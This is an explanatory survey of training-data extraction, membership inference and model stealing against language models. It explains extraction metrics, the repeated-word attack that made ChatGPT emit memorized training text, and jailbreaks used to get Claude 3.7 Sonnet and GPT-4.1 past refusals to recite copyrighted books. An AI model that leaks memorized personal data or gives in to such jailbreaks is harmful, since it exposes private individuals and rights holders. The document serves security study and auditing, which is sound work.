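# Training-Data Extraction, Membership Inference and Model Stealing Against Deployed Language Models, and Their Place in Evaluation Suites

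## What an outsider can learn from a model's answers

Training-data extraction, membership inference and model stealing are attempts to use a language model's answers to learn what its provider keeps private. A language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer theirs as production models, which the provider runs and customers reach through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from other programs. Customers have black-box access, meaning they can send text and read the reply but cannot see the training data or the weights (the billions of numbers that determine the model's behavior). Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though the training text often remains secret.

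Providers guard these internals partly for commercial reasons. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) points to the GPT-4 technical report, which withholds the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. But even when a provider publishes nothing about its model, outsiders can still see the model's answers, which depend on its weights and training data.

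### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. Its vocabulary is fixed: 32,000 tokens in Meta's LLaMA, around 100,000 in GPT-4. Many layers of arithmetic turn the tokens of the prompt into a single list of numbers, the hidden state, which in the LLaMA models is between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers long. A final matrix then converts the hidden state into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, with *p* for the prompt, *g(p)* for the hidden state and *W* for the final matrix,

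*z = W · g(p)*

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

*P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

The logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. The system draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation for the next token. Many APIs let the user set a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and make unlikely tokens more frequent.

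Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", with logits of 5 for "mat", 3 for "sofa" and 1 for "roof". Softmax gives them probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent at temperature 1, and 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent at temperature 2. The log-probabilities at temperature 1 are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, exactly two units apart, like the logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change any of the probabilities. Someone who sees every log-probability therefore knows every logit except for one constant that they all share.

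### How a passage gets into the weights

During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar, facts and style, but it sometimes memorizes a particular passage. Given the opening words of that passage, the model assigns each following token such a high probability that ordinary sampling reproduces the text.

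*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes memorization as the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights, such that information about whether the model trained on an example can be recovered from the model. The paper adds that models memorize some of their training data, but far from all of it. Extraction is the act of getting memorized data out of the model. A model may hold a passage that nobody has yet found a way to extract, and training it to refuse a request may hide a passage without removing it.

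Memorization can be necessary for accuracy, so it is not simply a defect that careful engineering would remove. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites theoretical work by Feldman in which a learner must memorize some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new examples. It also cites work by Brown and colleagues that constructs a next-symbol prediction task with the same property. A detail that occurs once in the data follows from no general rule, so a model must retain that occurrence to get the detail right. These results concern idealized tasks and do not establish how much a commercial model needs to memorize. NIST also notes that larger models, which have more capacity, are more prone to exact reconstruction of their data.

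### What an interface exposes

How much an outsider can learn depends on how much of the computation the interface returns. The most permissive interface would return all the logits for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues start from such an interface in building their method, though they say they knew of no production model that offered one.

A more restricted interface returns log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Production services typically return the top 5 or top 20 and hide the rest, according to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026). A stricter variant returns only the sampled token's log-probability. Developers ordinarily use these figures for tasks such as estimating how confident a model is in its answer.

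Some interfaces also, or instead, offer a control called logit bias. OpenAI defines it as a number from −100 to 100 that the system adds to the logit of a chosen token before sampling; the extremes ban the token or force it. Users can also use this control to measure the gap between two tokens' logits. In the toy case, a user who always receives the top-scoring token could raise the bias on "roof" until it displaces "mat", which happens at a bias of 4, the gap between their logits. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to find that point by repeatedly halving the search interval, so that each query doubles the precision. If the interface also returns the log-probability of "mat", subtracting the gap gives that of "roof", which the interface would not have reported.

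Even the shared constant can leak. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) assumes an interface that accepts biases and returns only the chosen token. Computers store logits and biases with limited precision, and the spacing between the values they can store changes at powers of two. The effect of rounding on the choice between two biased tokens therefore depends on the absolute size of their logits. Under stated assumptions about 32-bit arithmetic and a known range for the logits, an attacker can recover a pair of them exactly with at most 52 queries. Chen and Gong tested recovery on 11 public models from seven families.

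The lowest level of access provides only text. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *JUDGESTEALER* that most language-model APIs return nothing else. A user can still estimate some probabilities by submitting the same prompt a thousand times and counting how often each continuation appears. The counts approximate the probabilities of common tokens but give very little information about rare ones.

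Recent accounts of what providers allow conflict. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most commercial providers now expose only the sampled token's log-probability and have withdrawn logit bias, perhaps in response to published attacks. Yet a survey of API documentation in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists up to 20 alternatives per token for OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek, and up to 5 for Alibaba's Qwen. Part of the difference probably arises because some models do not accept every parameter their API documents. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page warns that parameter support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. On the company's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes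 an error message saying that log-probabilities are not allowed for such models. The claim of a general withdrawal therefore looks too broad, though it may hold for many of the newest models. Anyone judging whether an attack is practical has to check the particular model.

### Four aims

The first thing an outsider can learn is the content of the training data. For example, a reader who types the opening sentence of a novel and asks the model to continue can receive the next page of the real book. Personal data can leak in the same way. NIST notes that a model prompted with the words that precede someone's details in the training text can respond with that person's email address, phone number or location.

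Membership inference reveals much less than extraction, only whether the model was trained on a text the outsider already has. A novelist, for example, might want to know whether a provider trained on her manuscript. The usual evidence is that models tend to assign a higher probability to text from their training data than to comparable text from outside it. Even this can reveal private information. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was included discloses the diagnosis. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classifies both extraction and membership inference as attacks that use a model to learn about its data, and distinguishes them by whether the model outputs the original words. In practice, the two are used together. In an early extraction attack on GPT-2, which NIST describes, researchers generated text from many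 prefixes and then used a membership test to pick out what came from the training set.

Parameter recovery uses a model's answers to learn about its weights. With enough queries and some linear algebra, an outsider may be able to compute the length of the model's hidden state, which often correlates with the total number of weights, and in favorable conditions the final weight matrix as well. Carlini and colleagues recovered that matrix for two small OpenAI models, up to transformations that don't change the outputs, for under $20. So far, parameter recovery has reached only the last layer of commercial models.

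The fourth aim, making a working copy of a model, doesn't require the original's weights. For example, a small company could send thousands of its customers' questions to an expensive model and train a cheaper one on the answers. This is called distillation, and providers call it adversarial when it happens without their permission. Sun and colleagues used it to copy one narrow ability, judging the quality of texts. They collected scores from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seeing only the text of the replies, and trained a smaller judge that chose the better of two answers with up to 87.0 percent accuracy.

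Carlini and colleagues take the terms accuracy and fidelity from earlier work to describe copies of a model. A copy has accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some range of tasks, and fidelity if it gives nearly the same output on every input. Fidelity, which the company with the customer questions does not need, is far harder to achieve. NIST cites a result that extracting even a functionally equivalent model is computationally intractable in the general case.

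All four count as attacks on internals because each answer is evidence about everything that produced it. The training data shaped the weights, which produce the logits, which produce the text. NIST accordingly defines a privacy compromise to include unauthorized access to information about a model's training data, weights or architecture, whatever the route. The working copy fits least well because it reproduces what the weights do without revealing them, so Sun and colleagues separate "functionality extraction" from "component extraction". But it still copies the ability that the provider was protecting by keeping the weights private. "Attack" here refers to the technique, whatever the motive. The novelist has a legitimate question, and auditors run membership tests to measure how much a model leaks.

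### Jailbreaks, injections, leaked prompts and stolen files

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output, usually to obtain content that the provider forbids, such as instructions for causing harm. It makes no difference to the user whether the model memorized that content or composed it. But jailbreaks can also be used to extract memorized text. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover books from four production models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request.

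In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and they override the application developer's instructions. This works because language models receive instructions and data through a single channel. The attacker gains control over what the system does, often at the expense of its user. If he uses that control to steal something, it is usually whatever the system can access at that moment.

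Leaks from the context are more closely related to the attacks in this report. The context is everything the model receives during a conversation: the system prompt (the application developer's standing instructions), any documents the application has fetched, and the exchange so far. All of it may be confidential, and an outsider can obtain it through the model's answers. NIST reports that a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 percent of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The numerical channels can also be used for this, and the bias measurement in *Better Language Model Inversion* was meant to recover a hidden prompt. Some writers therefore use a broader definition. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) counts prompt theft as one of three kinds of model extraction, along with copying a model's functionality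 and extracting its training data.

The better reason for separating system prompts from memorized training data is that they are stored in different places, which determines how each can be protected. A system prompt is part of the input, so its owner knows exactly what it contains, can compare each answer against it before release, and can rewrite it in a minute. A memorized passage is spread across weights that the model also uses for everything else. The provider may not know the passage is there, and removing it means retraining the model or relying on "unlearning" methods that attackers have sometimes reversed.

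Intruders can also steal the weights themselves. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025) lists storage, distribution and online service interfaces as places from which an adversary may take a model. An intruder who copies the weights file has an exact copy of the model, and the defenses against this are those of ordinary computer security. An attacker who uses only the interface gets a fragment or an imitation of the model, and may look to the provider like any other paying customer.

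### Two hard cases

A model asked for a famous Shakespeare sonnet may produce all fourteen lines. By the definitions above, this is both memorization and training-data extraction, because the model produced the text from its weights. But the poem is on thousands of web pages, so the output reveals no secret and almost nothing about the composition of the training data. Anyone would have guessed that the data included the sonnet, and the output doesn't show which pages supplied it, so it can't settle a membership question about any one of them.

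Public text is still useful for measurement. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly complete texts of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two in the public domain and two in copyright, and released their full comparisons for the public-domain *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Text can also be public but owned, like a song still in copyright. Ahmed and colleagues report a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that both the output and the encoding in the weights can be infringing copies. The two US judgments they discuss found that training can be fair use, with limitations, in cases where the plaintiffs had not demonstrated substantial extraction. Whether a passage came from the weights, whether it was secret, and whether reproducing it was lawful are therefore separate questions.

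In the other case, a user mentions her sister's phone number in a chat, and the model then includes it in a draft. The model has repeated private information word for word, but it copied the number from its context, and its weights have not changed since before she typed it. The output therefore reveals nothing about the training data. If the number had been in a company document that the application fetched, and a stranger had got the model to reveal it, that would be a context leak. The literature does not always distinguish copying from context from leaking training data. For example, NIST mentions the repetition of private information from the conversation in a passage on training-data leaks.

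A fresh conversation usually shows whether the number came from the model's weights or from the earlier context. If the number still appears when the new context does not contain it, the weights are the likely source, provided that the service is not searching the web or consulting notes from earlier chats. If the provider later trained a new model on the conversation, the number would be training data, and a recitation by that model would be extraction. Extraction experiments face the same problem on a small scale, because their prompts often contain part of the target text. Only the words that the prompt did not supply can count as coming from the model.

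## Training-data extraction: what counts and how it is measured

In the usual test for extraction, researchers take 100 tokens from a passage they know is in the training data, give the model the first 50 (the prefix) and let it generate 50 more. If these exactly match the next 50 tokens in the original (the suffix), the passage is called discoverably extractable. Researchers repeat the test on thousands of passages and report the share that succeed as the model's extraction rate, which developers such as Google and Meta also publish when they release models. The lengths are a convention. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, mention earlier tests with prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens each, and others with prefixes of up to 500.

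This test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. The same prefix therefore always gets the same continuation, so one run per passage is enough.

Researchers mostly apply the test to open-weight models whose training data are public or partly known, because it requires the training text. It measures what a model would reveal to someone who already has half of the passage, and most attackers start with less.

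### Extraction without knowing the passage

An attacker who does not know what is in the training data can have the model generate text freely and then work out which parts are memorized. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports such an attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. This is the early attack that NIST describes. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web pages but had not released the collection, so the researchers could not search it for the model's outputs.

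They generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, the model started from an empty prompt. For the second, they set the temperature to 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so that the openings varied widely but the model could still follow a memorized passage once it had begun one. For the third, they started each sample with 5 to 10 tokens of text from the web.

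The next step was to rank the samples. The simplest score is perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token of a text a high probability:

*perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )*

Ranking samples by perplexity alone worked badly. Only 9 of 100 high-ranking samples from the first set were memorized, and many of the others just repeated a phrase such as "I love you". The researchers therefore looked for text whose perplexity under GPT-2 was low relative to a second measure, such as its perplexity under a smaller version of GPT-2 or its compressed size under zlib, a file-compression program. Comparing against zlib moves repeated phrases down the ranking because they compress well. A memorized string of random characters still ranks high, since it has low perplexity but hardly compresses at all.

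The researchers picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them on the web and had OpenAI check them against the original data. They confirmed 604, or 33.5 percent. With the best combination of sampling and ranking, the confirmed share was 67 percent. Most of the confirmed text was news, log files, licenses and similar material, but 46 samples named individuals in text other than news, and 16 gave a private person's contact details. Some of the strings occurred in only one training document.

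*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) replaced the manual checks with automatic matching against the published training sets of open models. One billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo 6B contained 591,475 different 50-token sequences from its training data, and 500 times as much output yielded more than 30 million. The count therefore depends heavily on how much output the attack generates. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats the results of these attacks as a loose lower bound on total memorization, and those of discoverable extraction as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover. The upper bound may not hold if the test uses greedy decoding, which misses passages that repeated sampling recovers.

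Also in 2023, Carlini and other colleagues published *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which used the known-passage test to study what makes text extractable. Extraction increased with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in the data, and prompt length. Hayes and colleagues later found the same effect of model size, with greedy rates of 0.76, 1.3 and 3.07 percent on the same emails for Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 12 billion weights. Because longer prompts extract more text, a model with a low rate on 50-token prefixes may have memorized much more that longer prefixes would extract.

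### One run or many

Commercial services usually sample tokens at random, and users can repeat a prompt. Hayes and colleagues therefore consider the probability that at least one of *n* samples contains a given passage. The passage is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if that probability is at least *p*.

Let *q* be the probability that a single sample reproduces the suffix. One sample misses with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent samples all miss with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The condition is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ ≥ *p*, which gives

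*n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)*

For *q* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.9 this is 229.1, so 230 samples are enough for a 90 percent chance of seeing the passage. A 50 percent chance takes 69 samples. A single greedy run may not produce the passage.

If the model's probabilities are available, researchers can calculate *q* without drawing 230 samples. They run the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of each correct token given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90 percent, *q* is only about 0.5 percent. An outsider whose interface returns only text must sample instead.

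Greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a passage because of a single token. In one example, Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the model chose another and never returned to the passage. Given the correct 37th token, every remaining correct token ranked first. Under top-k sampling with *k* = 40, which samples from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the whole suffix had a probability of 16.2 percent, or about one success in six tries.

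Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of 10,000 Enron email passages from Pythia 2.8B, whose training data includes those emails. With enough samples, the rate levelled off at 9.04 percent. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. But the greedy rate can also overstate the risk from a user with few tries. At *p* = 0.999, the sampling rate for Pythia 2.8B does not reach the greedy rate until *n* exceeds 169. Greedy rates can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher sampling rate at every *n* for a fixed *p*.

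Hayes and colleagues do not recommend particular values of *n* and *p*. One success in a thousand tries matters little for a stock phrase, but it may matter for a credit card number, which a thief can verify elsewhere. A provider could set *n* to the number of queries it allows a customer.

### Near matches

Requiring an exact match excludes outputs that differ only trivially from the source, such as by an extra space after a dash. Researchers allow for such differences by measuring the distance between token sequences. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, so an extra token early on doesn't make all the tokens after it count as mismatches.

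Calculating the probability that a model will output a near match takes a lot of computation, because it means summing the probabilities of every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two positions. Estimating the sum by sampling can take around 100,000 samples per passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses beam search, which extends the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and discards the rest. Adding up the probabilities of the near matches it finds gives a guaranteed lower bound on the total, with about as much computation as 20 samples.

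They tried this on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, a model family with published training data. For the largest model, with 32 billion weights, the extraction rates were:

| Criterion | Exact match | Up to 5 token edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% per sample | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The same model and passages thus give rates that differ by a factor of four, depending only on the definition. The rates stayed near zero on passages written after the model's training, so the looser criteria were not simply counting chance matches. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 sequences became extractable only when near matches counted. An exact test could never have found 1,289 of those, because they had zero probability of an exact match under top-k sampling.

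### Whole books

An extraction rate is an average over a dataset, so it can be low even when complete works can be extracted. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used to train its Llama models. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of 10 characters and, at each position, computed the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent for each correct token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

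Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96 percent. With the threshold raised to 50 percent per sample, coverage of that book was 43 percent. Coverage was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books. Popularity probably explains part of the difference, since quotations and copies of famous books are common on the web, but the developer's choices matter too. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, against 3.9 and 5.8 percent for DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size. Coverage also depends on the prefix length used in the test. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token ones.

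The test supplies a correct prefix at every position, so high coverage does not mean that someone could obtain the book. The researchers therefore also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, let it continue by beam search, and fed its own output back to it as context for the next stretch. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 (1 is identical). The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program inserted the next chapter heading there. The researchers present this as an extreme case, not representative of most of the books they tested. Ahmed and colleagues have since reported extracting long stretches of books from commercial systems as well.

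### Telling memory from prediction

The definition of discoverable extraction requires a match with training text, but a match can have causes other than memorization. For example, GPT-2 continues the sequence of whole numbers up to 100 with high probability. If a web page in its training data contains that sequence, the page passes the test for discoverable extraction, even though a model trained without the page would write the same thing.

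Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, deal with this by running the same procedure on comparable text from outside the training data. If *N* such control passages have been scored by their probability of being generated, a candidate passage gets the value

*p̂ = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)*

The researchers claim memorization only if *p̂* is at or below a false-positive rate (the share of texts outside the training data that the test wrongly flags) chosen in advance. For number sequences, the controls would score as high as the candidates, so the researchers would not claim memorization. The same applies when a prompt contains the target and asks the model to repeat it.

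The comparison also shows that false positives make up a larger share of apparent extraction when suffixes are short. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54 percent of 10-token suffixes from its training data, but the false-positive rate was 1.84 percent, about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the extraction rate was 0.74 percent and the false-positive rate was 0.04 percent, which came from a single control that turned out to be training text. However, a minimum length is a crude rule for private data. A ten-digit phone number is short, but nothing in the language predicts it, so a control set of other people's numbers should produce very few false positives.

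Other researchers have argued that extraction is poor evidence of memorization in general, since models sometimes complete text they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that the studies behind this argument did not rule out near-copies in the training data. Ruling out copied text is difficult in their own controls too. When they used a recent *Hunger Games* novel as the control for the first novel in the series, they had to remove its quotations from Poe's "The Raven".

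GPT-2 also reproduces the whole MIT license, a standard text that software developers attach to their code. Unlike a number sequence, the license's wording does not follow from any rule, so the model must have memorized it. But the license occurs thousands of times in the training data, so extracting it reveals little, as with the Shakespeare sonnet. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues account for this by calling a string *k*-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and occurs in at most *k* training documents. The license has a *k* in the thousands, while a phone number from a single page has a *k* of 1 and is far more likely to be a privacy problem.

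With controls in place, the threshold for counting a long passage as memorized is extremely low. Cooper and colleagues set it for four books and Llama 3.1 70B by taking the highest probability of any passage in a later book by the same author. The thresholds fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Each is the maximum from one control book, so it has no error rate. By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples to appear with 95 percent confidence. Drawing them at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3 percent of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 samples. The researchers therefore propose calling text extractably memorized only if it clears the threshold and appears within a realistic number of queries.

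### The same content in other words

A paraphrase that keeps every fact of a training passage but changes the wording fails the exact-match test and will usually fail an edit-distance test. This is often the right result for copyright, which protects expression. It is less satisfactory for privacy, because a model that reveals a patient's diagnosis in different words still reveals it. But if every restated fact counted as extraction, most of the facts a model can output would count as extracted data, even though many sources could have supplied them.

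Paraphrase matters most when the attacker wants to reuse the data for training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied the data that developers use after initial training to teach a model to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and behave safely. Developers curate this data carefully and regard it as a competitive asset. One stage of OLMo 2's post-training used 939,000 published examples, so the researchers could check the model's output against them.

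The researchers prompted the model with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. They expected it to continue with text from the later stage of training, because the marker appears only in that stage, and it did. They then used embeddings to find the training example closest to each output. Embeddings are lists of numbers that an auxiliary model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. In one case, the output had the same arithmetic question and worked solution as a training example but different wrong answers among the multiple-choice options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while the similarity based on Levenshtein distance was 0.699, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9. The researchers conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the extracted data at least tenfold.

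School arithmetic questions resemble one another, so a high similarity score is stronger evidence of memorization if comparable questions from outside the training set score lower. The researchers chose their similarity cutoff of 0.95 by inspecting examples. Whether the extracted data was memorized may not matter much to a competitor, because a model trained on it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. The method requires control over the markers around a conversation, which commercial services do not normally give users, so it does not transfer directly to those services.

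### Filling gaps instead of continuing

The tests described so far give the model the beginning of a passage because most language models generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a text with some or all tokens blanked out and fill in the blanks over several rounds, in any order. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the (*n*, *p*) definition to these models. For them, the probability *q* is the product of the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where the model fills it in.

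In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) showed LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B 50 tokens of each 100-token passage and varied which 50 they showed. Showing the first 25 and last 25 tokens extracted up to three times as many passages verbatim as showing the first 50. A test that uses only prefixes would therefore underestimate how much training data can be extracted from these models.

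The practical danger is greatest with redacted documents. If a court releases emails with the names and addresses blacked out, and a diffusion model has trained on the originals, an attacker can give the model the redacted text and have it fill in the gaps. In the experiments, this recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details as prompting with prefixes. The diffusion model LLaDA recovered 40.5 percent of email addresses, while the left-to-right model Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9 percent when given a prefix and decoded greedily. Llama did better when the attacker also ranked its guesses by how well they fitted the text after the gap.

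Wang and Asokan could not get accurate records of the models' original training data, so they trained the models for five more rounds on small datasets to produce memorization. They compared ways of prompting the models and did not estimate how much the models leak from their original training.

### Deduplication and differential privacy

Since repeated passages are easier to extract, developers can remove duplicates before training. Deduplication helps, but Carlini and colleagues warned that it cannot prevent all attacks. For GPT-2, OpenAI removed duplicate documents, which does not eliminate strings repeated within one page or passages quoted on many pages. Training also went through the data about 12 times, so the model could memorize even a page that appeared only once in the data. Catching partial and near copies requires comparing fragments across the entire collection, which takes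 computation, and a loose definition of a copy will remove some text that the developer wanted to keep.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let *M* be the training procedure and let *D* and *D′* be datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

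*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ*

To achieve differential privacy, developers typically cap each record's influence on every weight update and add random noise to the update. The guarantee also applies to any text the model later generates. With *ε* = 1, including a passage in one training record can raise the probability that it appears in a given sample by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, plus the small allowance *δ*. But the protection is per record, so if the passage occurs in ten records, the factor becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Developers who use differential privacy therefore still need to deduplicate their data.

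Training with differential privacy takes longer and usually produces a less accurate model. Carlini and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the model's failure to learn rare details. This fits the theoretical results on memorization by Feldman and by Brown and colleagues. The noise added during training hides a detail that occurs in one record, whether it is someone's phone number or the only account of an obscure event. At the time of the GPT-2 study in 2020, the developers of leading models such as GPT-3 and Google's T5 did not use differential privacy in training.

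## Extraction from production chat systems

The standard extraction test depends on a model continuing whatever text it receives, which chat products do not do. The developer first trains the model on web pages, books and code, then trains it further to hold conversations. The service also adds markers to each message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. As a result, the model starts a reply instead of continuing the user's text. Someone who pastes in the first half of a news article will probably get a summary, or a question about what to do with it.

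Users also usually can't see log-probabilities or control decoding, as tests on open-weight models require. The provider may have trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may also filter its output. When Ahmed and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, some replies came back empty, with a link to documentation about guardrails against reciting copyrighted material.

A low extraction rate on a chat product can therefore mean either that the model never memorized the text or that the test failed to extract text it had memorized. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how much memorized text a test can miss in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT by another method, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and prompted the same model (gpt-3.5-turbo) to complete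 them. It produced the exact ending for only 3.5 percent of them. A sibling model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75 percent of them.

ChatGPT had produced all of these passages before, so each time the standard test failed to extract one, it missed memorized text. The 3.5 percent is not an estimate for memorized text in general, because the sample contained only passages that the other method had extracted. Still, an auditor who ran the standard test on ChatGPT would have missed nearly all of the memorization that the researchers knew about.

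### ChatGPT in 2023

The other route was an attack now mainly of historical interest. With ordinary prompting, 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens that ChatGPT generated belonged to a copied sequence of at least 50 tokens, a lower share than for any other model in the study. The researchers then found that a repetitive request made the model drop its conversational style and write text like the web pages from its initial training. Copied text appeared about 150 times as often with this attack. Schneier on Security's *Extracting GPT's Training Data* (2023) quotes the researchers' summary, which says that copied text made up over 5 percent of the output in the strongest configuration.

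OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers compared the output with a nine-terabyte proxy corpus, which they built by merging four large public training collections. An output counted as extracted if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with that corpus. They chose this length after checking news articles too recent to be in the largest collections. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

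"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports extracting more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT with $200 of queries. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs checked for personal information, 16.9 percent contained memorized details, such as real people's email addresses and phone numbers.

The number of extracted passages is a lower bound. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while the proxy corpus contained only 70. Also, 93 percent of the extracted passages had appeared just once, which suggests more queries would have kept producing new ones. The researchers guess the total is closer to hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences. This estimate is much less certain, because it assumes that extraction from ChatGPT would grow with more queries as it did for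 the open model GPT-Neo 6B.

Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing, as is standard for software vulnerabilities. They thanked OpenAI for helping to mitigate it. After publication, Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reported that ChatGPT responded to requests to repeat a word with a warning about its content policy and terms of service, although the terms prohibited only automated data extraction.

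### Thirteen books and four services

The passages extracted from ChatGPT were mostly short, and the researchers could not choose which ones they got. Ahmed and colleagues instead tried to extract long passages from particular books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the providers' APIs. They used thirteen books, eleven under copyright in the United States and two in the public domain. Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized most of these books, so extraction was more likely to succeed on them.

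In the first of two phases, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue word for word. They went on to the second phase only if the reply contained an unbroken run of words that covered at least 60 percent of the rest of that opening text. They then supplied no more of the book and repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it wrote something like "The End", or they reached a fixed limit on requests.

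Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 required the researchers to bypass safeguards first. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

To score texts of this length, the researchers calculated near-verbatim recall, which is the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in order and in long blocks. A program finds the longest run of words that the two texts have in common, then repeats the search on either side of that run. It joins neighboring runs that are at most two words apart and discards anything still shorter than 20 words. In a second pass, it joins blocks that are up to ten words apart and discards those with fewer than 100 matched words. If the remaining blocks contain *m₁*, *m₂*, … matched words and the book has *B* words, then

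*near-verbatim recall = (m₁ + m₂ + …) / B*

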